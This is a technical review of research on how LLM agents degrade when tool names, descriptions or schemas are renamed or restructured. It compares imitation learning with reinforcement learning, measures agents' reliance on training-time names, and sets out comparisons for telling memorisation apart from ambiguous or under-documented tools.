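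The conclusion Gu and colleagues published at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, fits these mixed results. They write that training agents to imitate demonstrations "can amplify reliance on training-time interface forms" and that the agents' performance drops sharply in several environments. An earlier version of the paper stated this conclusion more generally.

### A change of one small word

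An older experiment shows that even slight changes in wording can hurt agents' performance. *AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 134 ALFWorld tasks after rewording some of the commands. One rewording changed "with" to "using" in the commands for cleaning, heating and cooling. Another replaced `go to` with `move to`. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Agent | Demonstrations from ALFWorld | Original commands | "with" becomes "using" | `go to` becomes `move to` |
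|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 22.4 | 23.1 | 24.6 |
| Model trained on AgentGym's data | Yes | 61.9 | 29.1 | 49.2 |
| AgentFLAN | Yes | 67.2 | 21.6 | 51.4 |
| AgentRefine | None | 44.8 | 50.0 | 51.5 |

The new preposition reduced AgentFLAN's performance to that of the untrained model, a larger drop than renaming `go to` caused. This is surprising because an agent has to move around in nearly every task, while only some tasks involve cleaning, heating or cooling. Perhaps the agents could detect a changed word more easily at the start of a line than in the middle. AgentRefine, which Fu and colleagues trained on invented environments with many different sets of commands, did no worse after either change. Its training did not include ALFWorld's commands, so it had not learned to use the old ones.

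The untrained model in the table is an imperfect control because it is Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, whereas Fu and colleagues trained their agents from the base version. Still, its score barely changed, so the new wording was probably not hard in itself.

### Carrying on as if the call had worked

The WebShop agent that kept writing `click` after being told to use `press` was looking for a men's dress shirt. Its first rejected call was `click[delft]`, to select an option on the page. After the error message, it moved on to the next choice and wrote `click[xx-large]`, as though the first call had gone through. An ALFWorld agent that had to examine a CD under a desk lamp did the same. The environment rejected `go to desk 1` with a message to use `navigate to`, and the agent then wrote `go to drawer 1`.

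In the shop, the two Qwen3 models made fewer than 0.4 legacy calls per task. Gemma3-4B made 4.0 per task with synonyms and scored 50.6, but with symbols it made only 0.09 and scored 75.0. Synonyms may be harder for such an agent because `press` is more likely than `z2` to prompt the old name `click`. AgentLM-7B's results with `find` and `press` are consistent with this. In SciWorld, however, all four trained models made more legacy calls with symbols than with synonyms. Gemma3-4B averaged 14.3 per task with symbols and 13.2 with synonyms, while every untrained model averaged less than 0.3.

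Agents can repeat habits from training even in an environment where nothing has been renamed. Fu and colleagues describe AgentFLAN trying to search a drawer and a countertop in SciWorld, which was not part of its training. Those places exist in ALFWorld but not in SciWorld.

A failure in AgentBench's database environment looks different. The agent was asked how many medals the United States had won. It could run a query with `Execute` or answer with `Reply`, both new names. It used `Reply` correctly but, without running a query, gave "Total", a column heading, as its answer. It then made up further questions from the user and answered those with column headings too. The agent made no legacy calls, so a count of old names would miss the error. One example can't establish that the renaming caused the error, since the agent might have done the same under the old names.

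### Which name agents prefer

Interface Reliance measures which of two valid names an agent uses, with 1 meaning no preference. In AgentBench's ALFWorld, AgentLM-13B scores 15.5 and AgentLM-70B scores 9.9, while the two untrained models score 0.96 and 1.23.

A value of 15.5 is about as high as possible, since the formula gives it for an agent that uses old names 14 or 15 times in a task and never uses new ones. Gu and colleagues also added 0.5 or 2 to each count instead of 1, and the resulting values, 29.8 and 8.3, correspond to the same 14 or 15 uses. But the names here are the labels `THOUGHT` and `ACTION`, so the value shows that the agent keeps to a fixed output format rather than that it always chooses the same tool. In AgentGym's ALFWorld, where the commands have two names, the trained models' values are between 1.1 and 4.4.

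SciWorld has the highest values among the AgentGym environments, from 2.7 for Qwen3-8B to 7.7 for Gemma3-4B. Before training, all four models had values below 0.9, which means they slightly or strongly preferred the synonyms, so training reversed their preference. In the operating-system environment, by contrast, untrained GPT-3.5 has a value of 2.7, higher than AgentLM-13B's 1.4. The old name there is `bash`, a widely used command line, and a model needs no agent training to prefer it to `exec`.

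In WebShop, AgentLM-13B shows the same mismatch between preference and performance as AgentLM-70B. Its preference value is exactly 1.00, although it lost more than 90% of its score when only synonyms were valid. An agent that chose actions by their meaning would not have lost so much, so Gu and colleagues can't be right, in the case of WebShop, that values near 1 mean an environment remains "largely governed by semantic cues".

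A lack of valid calls could again explain the number. The value also stays at 1.00 with all three constants, as it would if nearly all the counts were zero. Another possibility is that the old names help the agent just by being in the prompt. The agent might then be able to use either name but do worse when the familiar words are removed. In the version of the shop that accepts both names, the score should be close to zero under the first explanation and close to 61 under the second.

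### Reliance during training

Gu and colleagues also tracked Qwen3-8B as it trained for eight epochs, or passes through the training data, on demonstrations that Zeng and colleagues had collected. In the database environment, the score with the original names rose at first, while the scores with new names fell and Interface Reliance increased. Later, the scores with new names recovered, the gap narrowed, and Interface Reliance fell slightly. A developer who checked only the original score and stopped training early could have picked the version that depended most on the old names.

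The recovery was weaker in the operating-system environment and appeared mainly with symbols. Gu and colleagues infer that shortcuts are harder to overcome when names carry no meaning, but a recovery with symbols and not with synonyms suggests that they are easier to overcome. The test has only 144 tasks, so each score has a margin of error of up to 8 points, and small changes between epochs may be noise.

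There was no such recovery in SciWorld. Both Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-4B still did much worse with new names after eight epochs, and their reliance stayed high. More training on the same demonstrations helped in some environments but not in others.

### Many tools and few examples

Gu and colleagues propose that shortcuts form when an agent has to learn many tools from limited data, because memorising which string tends to come next is easier than learning what 26 actions do. They suggest collecting more demonstrations or introducing tools in stages, since an agent with few tools and plenty of demonstrations has a better chance of learning what each tool does.

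The table gives the size of the training data for six AgentGym environments, and the legacy calls that Qwen3-8B made after training on it.

| Environment | Tools | Demonstrations | Average steps | Legacy calls per task, synonyms | Legacy calls per task, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 26 | 2,120 | 19.9 | 3.69 | 6.70 |
| ALFWorld | 13 | 2,420 | 13.3 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Weather | 19 | 311 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
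| TextCraft | 3 | 374 | 8.0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| WebShop | 2 | 3,930 | 5.1 | 0.04 | 0 |
| SQLGym | 1 | 3,000 | 1.0 | 2.31 | 9.56 |

The results on SciWorld, ALFWorld, TextCraft and WebShop are consistent with the proposal, as is the contrast between the two versions of the shop. AgentLM had 351 shop demonstrations and its performance collapsed, while the AgentGym models had 3,930 and mostly maintained theirs. But AgentLM was also built on an older model and trained on different data alongside the demonstrations, and any of these differences could explain the contrast.

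The Weather results do not fit this account. Weather has 19 tools and only 311 demonstrations, about 16 per tool compared with 82 in SciWorld, so it should produce the worst shortcuts. Yet Qwen3-8B made no legacy calls there, whether the new names were mild synonyms (`get_elevation` becomes `fetch_elevation`) or symbols such as `z10`. SQLGym contradicts the account in the other direction. Gu and colleagues cite it as a case where learning the meaning should be easy, because it has a single action and 3,000 demonstrations. But after training, Qwen3-8B used the old label `sql` 9.6 times per task when the new one was a symbol, up from 0.8 before.

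Task length might explain the results on SciWorld and ALFWorld at least as well as the number of tools does. Their demonstrations are by far the longest in the table, and a longer task gives an agent more chances to use an old name and to repeat it. In these environments, tasks get longer as the number of tools rises, so comparing the environments cannot separate the two effects.

Gu and colleagues base their explanation on that kind of comparison. They did not vary the number of tools or demonstrations within one environment while keeping everything else fixed. SciWorld would suit such a test. For example, the same model could be trained on 200, 700 and all 2,120 demonstrations, and separately on tasks that need only a few of the 26 actions.

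## Imitation and reinforcement learning compared

The agents whose scores fell most under new names had learned by imitation, while Elkoussy and Perez's model, which kept most of its score, had learned from its own attempts. This fits a common view, summed up in the title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). But the agents also differed in their underlying models, tools and aliases, so the training method may not explain the gap. Lv and colleagues removed those differences by training one model both ways on the same tools.

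### One model trained twice

Lv and colleagues built a sandbox of twelve tools for looking up places in Beijing. One tool turns a place's name into coordinates, another finds the telephone number at given coordinates, and others calculate distances and ticket prices. An agent that needs the telephone number of a named place must therefore get its coordinates first. Each task takes one to six tool calls. They gave the places random names and numbers, and used different places for training and testing, so that a model could not answer from memory.

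Both models started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used the same 6,050 training samples. The imitation model trained for 800 steps on recorded solutions. The reinforcement-learning model trained for 280 steps, with 80% of the reward for a correct answer and 20% for the right format. On 880 test tasks with the original tools, the starting model solved 29.3%, the imitation model 82.3% and the reinforcement-learning model 91.4%.

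Five of the tests concern names and the wording of calls. (Others changed the tools' rules, the order in which they depend on one another, or the whole subject area.)

| Test | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | The name gains a small word or a digit | `get_adult_cost_by_name` becomes `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` |
| Synonym | A new name has the same meaning | `fetch_grownup_price_using_name` |
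| Random identifier | The new name means nothing | `Tool_r6t7` |
| Schema keyword | A different fixed word introduces the arguments in every call | `args` becomes `arguments` |
| Forbidden name | The name stays, but its description rules out the old use and another tool takes over the job | `get_adult_cost_by_name` now calculates only service fees |

In every test except the one with keywords, Lv and colleagues changed one tool at a time (the distance tool, the coordinates tool or the adult ticket tool) and left the other eleven unchanged.

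The keyword made no difference to either trained model. Synonyms did little harm, with the imitation model keeping 92% to 99% of its accuracy and the reinforcement-learning model at least 96%. The imitation model also kept 99% of its accuracy when the distance tool's name gained "the" or the coordinates tool's name gained "for", but only 81% when the ticket tool's name gained a "1". Adding the digit reduced accuracy as much as replacing the whole name with the random identifier `Tool_r6t7`, and it led to more failed calls, about 17% of the total compared with 7%. As with `press` in the simulated shop, the near-match may have prompted the model to use the old name, although this doesn't explain why the other two insertions were harmless.

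### Random identifiers

The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved when one tool had a random identifier. The figure in brackets is the share of its original accuracy that the model kept.

| Model | Original names | Distance tool renamed | Coordinates tool renamed | Ticket tool renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.3 | 22.5 (77%) | 23.2 (79%) | 21.6 (74%) |
| Imitation, 200 steps | 65.6 | 44.9 (68%) | 41.7 (64%) | 59.2 (90%) |
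| Imitation, 800 steps | 82.3 | 60.2 (73%) | 68.4 (83%) | 66.8 (81%) |
| Reinforcement learning, 160 steps | 81.8 | 75.8 (93%) | 75.5 (92%) | 72.7 (89%) |
| Reinforcement learning, 280 steps | 91.4 | 87.8 (96%) | 91.0 (100%) | 79.2 (87%) |

Lv and colleagues conclude that imitation produces a "brittle symbolic anchoring that degrades as fitting increases", while reinforcement learning teaches an agent what the tools do. Their results support the claim about reinforcement learning better than the claim about imitation. Between 200 and 800 steps of imitation, accuracy with random identifiers rose for all three tools, and the share of accuracy kept after renaming rose for two.

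The untrained model also lost about a quarter of its accuracy, although it had never practised with these tools. Names like `calculate_distance_by_coords` describe what a tool does, so any model may do worse without them. The 800-step imitation model kept a slightly smaller share of its accuracy than the untrained model on the distance tool, and a larger share on the other two. The difference in gaps is less favourable to imitation, at 15 points for the distance tool and 8 for each of the others. For the final reinforcement-learning model, it is −3, −6 and 4. The two measures lead to different conclusions about whether imitation made the agent more dependent on names, but reinforcement learning does better than imitation on both.

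Part of that lead could come from the reinforcement-learning model being generally better at the tasks. The 160-step version is a fairer comparison because, with the original names, it solved almost exactly as many tasks as the final imitation model. With random identifiers it was still ahead by 16, 7 and 6 points, and each difference is larger than its margin of error of about 4 points. That margin covers only the choice of test tasks, and a second training run of either method might have given different results.

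The shares also understate the damage, since many of the 880 tasks don't need the renamed tool. In another test, Lv and colleagues made one tool return an error every time and offered a spare, which the imitation model rarely used. That model solved 58.8% of the tasks with a broken distance tool, against 60.2% when the tool worked but had a random name, so renaming it was nearly as harmful as breaking it. Renaming did about two-thirds as much damage as breaking for the coordinates tool, and about two-fifths as much for the ticket tool. For the reinforcement-learning model, renaming the ticket tool still did about a third as much damage as breaking it.

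It is less clear why reinforcement learning helped. Lv and colleagues argue that an agent that loses reward for failed calls has to study the descriptions. But the names never changed during that training, so an agent that relied on them would have earned the same reward. Reinforcement learning may instead have helped because it changed the model less. Its learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was one-thirtieth of the rate for imitation, and *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that models trained with reinforcement learning stay closer to the original. That would explain why the model could still read a schema, but not why it kept a larger share of its accuracy than the untrained model on all three tools. The training therefore probably improved its ability to read a schema as well.

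The pattern also holds beyond the artificial tools. When Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a live service that calculates driving distances and retrained both versions, the one trained with reinforcement learning again kept more of its accuracy under new names.

### A familiar name for the wrong tool

The forbidden-name test is harder, because the old name is still on the list. In one version, the description of `search_map_coordinates` states that the tool returns only the fixed coordinates of the Eiffel Tower, for testing the connection. An agent that calls it out of habit gets a normal-looking result and no error. These are the shares of original accuracy that each model kept:

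| Model | Distance tool | Coordinates tool | Ticket tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78% | 65% | 70% |
| Imitation, 200 steps | 78% | 49% | 32% |
| Imitation, 800 steps | 63% | 69% | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning, 280 steps | 75% | 80% | 70% |

Here the reinforcement-learning model does about as well as the untrained one and is clearly better only on the coordinates tool. The imitation model is clearly worse than the untrained one on two of the three tools. It also calls the forbidden tool far more often than the reinforcement-learning model does, at rates of 22, 8 and 23 for the three tools, compared with 6, 0.1 and 5.

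Habit therefore accounts for much of the imitation model's loss, but it can't account for all of the reinforcement-learning model's loss. With the coordinates tool, that model almost never called the forbidden name and still lost a fifth of its accuracy. It made about 8% fewer calls than usual, so it may have skipped the step instead of looking for the replacement.

### Reinforcement learning in the simulated household

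In Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, reinforcement learning again mostly withstands a change of names, with one striking exception. Kim and colleagues turned the household commands of ALFWorld into 13 tools and trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used two forms of reinforcement learning: GRPO, which Lv and colleagues also used, and GiGPO, which additionally compares single steps taken from the same situation in different attempts. At test time they changed the tools in two stages:

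- With the original tools, the agent writes `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`.
- With new names for all tools and arguments, it has to write `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")`.
- With new names and a merger of the 13 tools into five, it has to write `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`.

Their main interest was the harness, the software around the model that controls what information the model gets. The sparse harness describes each tool in one line. The middle one also lists the tools that are valid at each step, and the rich one adds full descriptions and a note of what the agent is carrying. Each cell gives the percentage of 274 tasks solved with the original tools, the renamed tools and the merged tools, averaged over three runs.

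| Agent | Sparse harness | Middle harness | Rich harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 1.3 / 7.2 / 5.4 | 3.3 / 16.5 / 5.2 | 13.9 / 16.8 / 14.6 |
| 3B, GRPO | 56.0 / 19.7 / 5.2 | 61.7 / 53.2 / 24.3 | 69.7 / 65.6 / 60.9 |
| 3B, GiGPO | 65.6 / 63.4 / 30.8 | 83.2 / 76.4 / 56.4 | 82.1 / 80.0 / 71.0 |
| 7B, untrained | 7.4 / 7.9 / 13.5 | 16.1 / 30.3 / 26.6 | 29.0 / 26.3 / 35.8 |
| 7B, GRPO | 55.6 / 54.3 / 2.7 | 76.2 / 78.2 / 63.6 | 77.9 / 74.8 / 53.0 |
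| 7B, GiGPO | 81.0 / 74.9 / 33.2 | 83.0 / 83.0 / 37.8 | 86.9 / 82.5 / 69.6 |

Eleven of the twelve trained agents lost less than 9 points when only the names changed. The exception was the smaller model trained with GRPO and the sparse harness, which fell from 56.0% to 19.7%. The same model and training method lost only 8.5 points with the middle harness. The middle harness may help because its list of valid tools repeats the new names at every step, so the agent can copy them.

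Compared with the untrained models, the trained agents seem to depend a little more on the old names than their raw losses suggest. The untrained models usually did better with the new names, which are more descriptive, so the difference in gaps is positive for all twelve trained agents. It is typically about 8 points and at worst 42. Some of this may be a ceiling effect. The larger GiGPO agent with the middle harness solved 83.0% under both sets of names, and clearer names help less when an agent already succeeds so often.

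Merging the tools hurt performance far more. The larger GRPO agent with the sparse harness dropped to 2.7%, below the untrained model's 13.5%. Merging tests more than renaming, since the agent must also choose an operation through an argument. With the sparse harness, 81% of the larger GiGPO agent's calls had an invalid form, compared with about 4% with the rich harness. It wrote calls such as `GoTo("countertop 1")` and `GoToLocation("shelf 1")`, which use neither the old name nor the new one. These are not legacy calls, but they clearly come from the old habit of writing a verb followed by a place.

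The household results fit Lv and colleagues' conclusion that an agent trained by reinforcement learning on one set of names can usually work with another, but they also show that this training doesn't guarantee it. Kim and colleagues trained no agents by imitation, so their results can't show whether imitation would have done worse.

### Changing the names during training

Lin and colleagues tested whether the problem is caused by keeping names fixed during training rather than by imitation itself. They trained models on 3,981 moves from solved games of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In training, the moves were always called "up", "down", "left" and "right". At test time, the prompt gave them new labels, such as the digits 1 to 4. As training went on, success with the new labels typically rose briefly and then fell to almost zero.

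In a follow-up test, the prompt still asked for digits, but the game accepted only the old words. An agent that followed the instructions would fail every time. The trained models succeeded nearly as often as in the ordinary game, so they could still solve the puzzle but had ignored the new labels.

Lin and colleagues addressed this by drawing four random words for the moves in every training example and explaining them in the prompt. This greatly improved success with unseen labels, and success in the trap collapsed, as expected of a model that reads the prompt. When the demonstrations also included written reasoning, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning on Sokoban and an arithmetic card game. However, the reasoning came from a model first trained on each task by reinforcement learning, so the result cannot be credited to imitation alone.

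Lv and colleagues tried a similar remedy for their tool-using agent. They altered 30% of the demonstrations. Some had new tool names and reworded descriptions, some contained unexpected feedback that the agent had to recover from, and some ended in an error that made refusal the right answer. The table shows the effect on the forbidden-name test for the ticket tool, where ordinary imitation had done worst.

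| Demonstrations, 800 steps | Loss, as a share of original accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 50.4% |
| Refusals only | 38.9% |
| Unexpected feedback only | 30.1% |
| New names and descriptions only | 14.9% |
| All three | 4.1% |

New names and descriptions account for most of the improvement. With only this change, the imitation model lost half as much as the reinforcement-learning model, which lost 29.6% on the same test after training with fixed names. In this test, varying the names mattered more than the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning. The other two alterations also helped, perhaps because the text from the environment is more useful in demonstrations where something goes wrong.

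However, the test resembles the training because both use synonyms, although Lv and colleagues generated the altered names used in training without reference to the test. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote tool schemas in nine ways, including renaming, merging and splitting tools. They trained Qwen3-4B by imitation or reinforcement learning, on either the original schema or a mixture. With either method, training on the original schema alone left most of the model's sensitivity to these changes in place. Training on the mixture helped with the kinds of change it contained, and with new combinations of them, but not with new kinds. Imitation on the mixture also lowered scores on other versions of the schema, but reinforcement learning did not.

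Tajdini and colleagues offer an explanation for this limit. Ordinary training scores each example separately, so an agent can learn a separate habit for every set of names it meets, and nothing rewards it for treating them alike. The consistency training that restored their WebShop agent therefore adds a penalty for choosing differently under two sets of names for the same request. If p(a) is the probability of choosing tool a under one set and q(a) the probability of choosing its counterpart under the other, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ:

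D = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a)/q(a))

The penalty is zero when the agent makes the same choices under both sets of names. If the agent picks the right one of two tools with probability 0.9 under neutral names but only 0.6 under the new ones, the penalty is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31.

In their tests of function calling, changes that had not appeared in training reduced the accuracy of an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning by nearly 25%, and the new method recovered 10.5%. It also did better than training on varied interfaces without the penalty. The changes went beyond names, which may be why the ordinary agent lost much more accuracy than most of Kim and colleagues' agents did from renaming alone. The comparison with ordinary training somewhat overstates the penalty's benefit, because the new method replaces every tool name with a neutral identifier during testing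 as well as training. Renaming a tool has little effect on an agent that only ever receives names like `function_01`, whatever it learned from the penalty.

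## What a lower score under new names shows

If an agent's score falls when its tools get new names, its success depended on the old names in some way. The fall doesn't show that the agent memorised those names during agent training. Qi and colleagues counted how often Llama 3.1 8B chose a wrong or nonexistent tool before and after they fine-tuned it on tools with their original names, using a method called Gorilla.

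| | Errors with the original names | Errors after the right tool is renamed | Renaming gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 22.7% | 50.4% | 27.7 points |
| After fine-tuning | 13.2% | 58.9% | 45.7 points |

Fine-tuning added 18 points of the 45.7-point gap in the second row. The other 27.7 were there before it, so something other than memorised names must have made the new names hard for the original model. A tester who saw only the second row might blame memorised names for the whole gap.

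### When the name was the documentation

People who write tool descriptions often rely on the name to convey part of what the tool does. Suppose a tool called `cancel_order` has the description "Takes an order number and a reason". If a tester renames it `tool_7`, nothing in the schema indicates that it cancels anything, and even an agent that reads every word has to guess what the tool does.

*OpaqueToolsBench* tests what happens when documentation is missing. One part has 150 simple tasks with two to four tools each. The tools have names like `function_1` and `function_2`, and other parts of the schema are missing. With descriptions but no argument names, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini solved none of the tasks, because they kept calling the tools without arguments. With full documentation, the score was 95%. Argument names helped more than descriptions here. With argument names but no descriptions,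 both models solved about 75% of the tasks after a program had only reworded the documentation.

In the hardest version, the schemas had neither. GPT-5 solved no tasks when a program only reworded the schemas, but solved 80% when another program first tried out the tools and wrote down what it found. The tools were still called `function_1` and `function_2`, so the models had failed because they lacked information about the tools rather than because the names were unfamiliar.

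In a simpler chess task from the same benchmark, the agent chooses at each turn between three chess engines with identical schemas but different strengths. GPT-5 chose the strongest engine 25% of the time without a description of the differences and 100% of the time with one.

Unlike these tests, Liu and colleagues' work on rewritten schemas changed names while leaving the rest of the schema complete. It gave every model the same 2,748 tasks, using 168 invented tools for things like home heating and calendars. When names such as `set_thermostat` were replaced with strings such as `fn_1748c5` and the descriptions were kept, the scores of eight of the nine models changed by at most 3 percentage points. The ninth, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 54% to 27%. The 14-billion-parameter version lost only 3 points, and the 32-billion one lost none. Removing the descriptions and keeping the names changed no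 model's score by more than 4 points.

Names and descriptions therefore largely duplicated each other on these tools, and most models could manage with either one. They may duplicate each other less on real tools. On 200 tasks from an established benchmark, removing the descriptions cut the score of Qwen3.5-27B from 73% to 50%. A description with too little detail might also explain why GPT-5-mini did so much worse with symbols than with synonyms in the simulated shop.

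### One new name among familiar ones

The renaming in the first table is part of a larger experiment. Qi and colleagues changed tool names, descriptions and argument names, first separately and then together. They used about 1,000 requests from two public collections, with at most ten tools on each list. In one example, a user wants the euro-to-dollar exchange rate on a past date, and the right tool is `currency_conversion.get_rate`. Its name becomes `fx_historical_lookup`, its argument `date` becomes `temporal_ref`, and its new description uses foreign-exchange jargon.

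The published error rates include wrong arguments for only some of these changes, so the table converts them all to the same two measures. If w is the share of requests where the model chose the wrong tool, and u is the share of the remaining requests with wrong arguments, the total error rate is w + (1 − w) × u.

| What changed | Wrong tool: Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong tool: Qwen3.5-9B | Any error: Llama 3.1 8B | Any error: Qwen3.5-9B |
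|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23% | 19% | 32% | 29% |
| Tool name | 50% | 48% | 57% | 54% |
| Description | 32% | 29% | 41% | 38% |
| Argument names | 26% | 21% | 46% | 43% |
| All three | 47% | 42% | 60% | 57% |

Changing the tool name alone raised total errors by about 25 points, compared with about 14 for new argument names and 9 for a new description. Changing all three was only about 2 points worse than changing just the tool name. The models chose the wrong tool a little less often when everything changed than when only the tool name did, perhaps because `fx_historical_lookup` fits a description full of jargon better than it fits the plain original.

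Recent large models make fewer errors, but their error rates also rise under new names. Without extended reasoning, GPT-6.1 Sol chose the wrong tool for 3.9% of requests with the original names and 19.6% with the new ones. For Kimi K3, the figures were 4.9% and 26.7%.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 3 points or less that most models lost with strings like `fn_1748c5`. The descriptions stayed accurate in both experiments, and a random string should be harder than `fx_historical_lookup`. The most likely explanation is that Liu and colleagues renamed every tool, while Qi and colleagues renamed only the correct one. In the exchange-rate example, `currency_conversion.get_latest_rate` and `currency_conversion.convert` are still on the list, and both names resemble the request more than the correct tool's name does. A model can choose one of them by mistake without remembering any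 old name.

The two experiments also treated mistakes differently. Models in the first could try again after calling a tool that didn't exist, but in the second, a single wrong choice counted as an error. The published error rate combines calls to nonexistent tools with calls to the wrong tool on the list, so it doesn't show which mistake was more common.

Lv and colleagues also renamed one tool at a time. The other eleven kept their familiar names, which may be part of why even the untrained model did worse.

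### Names the model expects

Models learn common tool names from public code and documentation. To measure which names models had learned, Qi and colleagues used the same method as in their test of argument names, but gave the models no list of tools. On average, a model's most frequent tool name made up 61% to 78% of its answers.

They then offered the right tool under the model's favourite name or another one, with a reworded description. With the favourite name, Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tool for only 5% or 6% of requests. With the other name, it chose the wrong tool for 18% of requests where its preference had been weakest and 79% where it had been strongest. The other models showed the same pattern. The new description may have added some errors, but it is unlikely to explain why errors rose so steeply with the strength of the preference.

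*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* makes use of such expectations. Its method, PA-Tool, gives each tool a name that suits the model:

1. The model reads the tool's description and proposes a name 32 times, with some randomness.
2. For each proposal, a program counts how many of the others are nearly the same. The number of characters that may differ is a fifth of the length of the longest proposal, so three if that has 15 characters.
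3. The proposal with the most near-matches becomes the tool's name. If there is a tie, the winner is the one closest to the name the model gives when randomness is turned off.

For a tool called `DietTool`, the proposals included `diet_tracker`, `calorie_tracker` and `eatwise`, and the method chose `diet_insights`. The researchers also tested a simpler version that skips the sampling and uses the name the model generates with randomness turned off. Each cell below shows the percentages of correct answers with the original names, the simpler version and PA-Tool.

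| Model | Choosing between similar tools | Choosing several tools | Noticing that no tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.0 / 57.7 / 65.7 | 79.1 / 70.4 / 80.5 | 43.6 / 39.8 / 60.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 / 64.6 / 70.4 | 78.7 / 78.9 / 88.3 | 53.5 / 51.5 / 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.7 / 49.1 / 50.0 | 75.1 / 63.4 / 72.6 | 83.6 / 82.9 / 86.2 |

PA-Tool's names raised eight of these nine scores, in one case by 17 points. (The paper describes the improvement as consistent across all subtasks, but Qwen2.5-3B got slightly worse at choosing several tools.)

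The simpler version lowered Llama 3.2 3B's score on choosing several tools by 9 points and Qwen2.5-3B's by 12, even though the models had proposed the names themselves. With the same model and tools, scores under two sets of new names differed by as much as 21 points. In a renaming test, an unlucky set of aliases can therefore cause a large drop even in a model that has had no training on the tools. Ambiguity may be one reason, since the model names each tool without seeing the others and can give similar tools similar names.

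The types of error suggest that PA-Tool's names did more than match the model's habits. On tasks that require choosing a tool, Llama 3.1 8B made 958 errors with the original names and 715 with the new ones.

| Type of error | Original names | PA-Tool's names |
|---|---|---|
| A nonexistent tool, or one with a confusingly similar name | 80 | 16 |
| An existing tool with a similar function | 271 | 206 |
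| An unrelated tool | 607 | 493 |

The paper emphasises the 80% fall in naming errors, but these were only 64 of the 243 errors that disappeared. The other 179 were mostly poor choices among existing tools. The new names probably made it clearer what each tool does, so part of the gain came from supplying missing information rather than from matching the model's expectations. Another language model sorted the errors into types, and some errors could reasonably fit more than one type.

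Such expectations can persist after further training. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the original names, PA-Tool's names still raised its score for choosing several tools from 82.8% to 89.9%. So a trained agent could do badly with aliases that conflict with what it learned from general text, even if it had not memorised the names used in its training.

### Changes of format

A software update that renames tools often reorganises them too, as when GitHub merged four tools into `issue_read`. Liu and colleagues separated these changes. An adapter translated every call back to the original tools, and the researchers checked that the correct calls under each new schema led to the same actions and results. About 50,000 such checks turned up three programming errors, all before they tested any models. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, before any training on the tools:

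| Change | What it affects | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 77% |
| Random strings as tool names | Labels | 75% |
| No descriptions | Labels | 78% |
| Arguments in a different order | Order | 78% |
| Arguments grouped inside another argument | Structure | 77% |
| One tool split into several, by argument value | Structure | 76% |
| All tools in a subject area merged into one | Structure | 36% |
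| Several calls to open, fill in and confirm each action | Structure | 28% |
| Tools hidden until the agent asks for them | Structure | 7% |

Changing the labels made almost no difference to scores, while three of the structural changes lowered them by 41 to 70 points. The size of the drop depends on the model as well as the change. Merging the tools in each area lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by only 1 point, but the drop was 64 points when each merged tool also took its arguments as a single grouped object.

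A test that seems to change only names can also change the structure of the task. When the researchers put the subject area in front of each name, so that `set_thermostat` became `climate_set_thermostat`, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 77% to 70%. But this version also showed the model all 168 tools at once, instead of the 13 to 18 for one area. With the full list and the original names, the model scored 71%, so the longer list accounted for about 6 points of the drop and the prefix for about 1.

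### Why a drop still matters

If a supplier renames its tools and an agent starts to fail, the failure is just as bad for the user whether or not the new names were ambiguous. This is a good reason to test agents with names they are likely to encounter, but a weaker reason to test them with aliases such as `z2`, which few suppliers would choose. The cause of the failure does matter to whoever has to fix the agent, because rewriting a tool description is much cheaper than retraining the agent with varied names.

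Legacy calls are more direct evidence of memorised names than a lower score is. A vague description can make an agent choose the wrong tool, but it can't explain why the agent writes `click` when the schema lists only `press`. Gu and colleagues' results from the simulated science laboratory are good evidence of this kind because legacy calls were rare before training and common after it.

But even an untrained model will call an old name that is still in its context. When Liu and colleagues merged the tools in each area, the original names stayed in the schema as values of an argument called `operation`. Qwen3-4B often called them as if they were still tools, and the software rejected two-thirds of its calls. When the software was changed to run such calls, the share of tasks the model solved rose by 38 percentage points. In other tests, models copied original names from the record of their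 own earlier calls.

A model may also guess an old name because it is the obvious one. Many models would try `send_email` when asked to send an email, but none would guess `tool_c` for tripling a number and adding 1. A call to an old name is therefore the strongest evidence of memorisation when the name is arbitrary, appears nowhere in what the agent receives, and is rare in the untrained model's calls.

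### Matching causes to comparisons

Each of these comparisons should use the same tasks throughout and change only what the second column lists.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent memorised names in training | Old and new names, before and after training, with a count of legacy calls | The gap and the legacy calls both grow with training |
| The description lacks information | Meaningless names, with the original description and with a fuller one | The fuller description removes most of the drop |
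| The new name is ambiguous or misleading | Several different aliases for each tool | The drop varies widely between aliases |
| Other tools on the list sound more suitable | New names for the right tool only, and for all tools | The drop shrinks when all tools have new names |
| The new name goes against general conventions | Names the untrained model would expect, and equally clear names it would not | The untrained model does worse with the unexpected names |
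| The format changed too | The new format with the original names | The score falls without any renaming |

The untrained model is the best first comparison, because testing it requires no further training. If renaming lowers its score as much as the trained agent's, and neither score is close to zero, there is little reason to attribute the drop to the agent's training.

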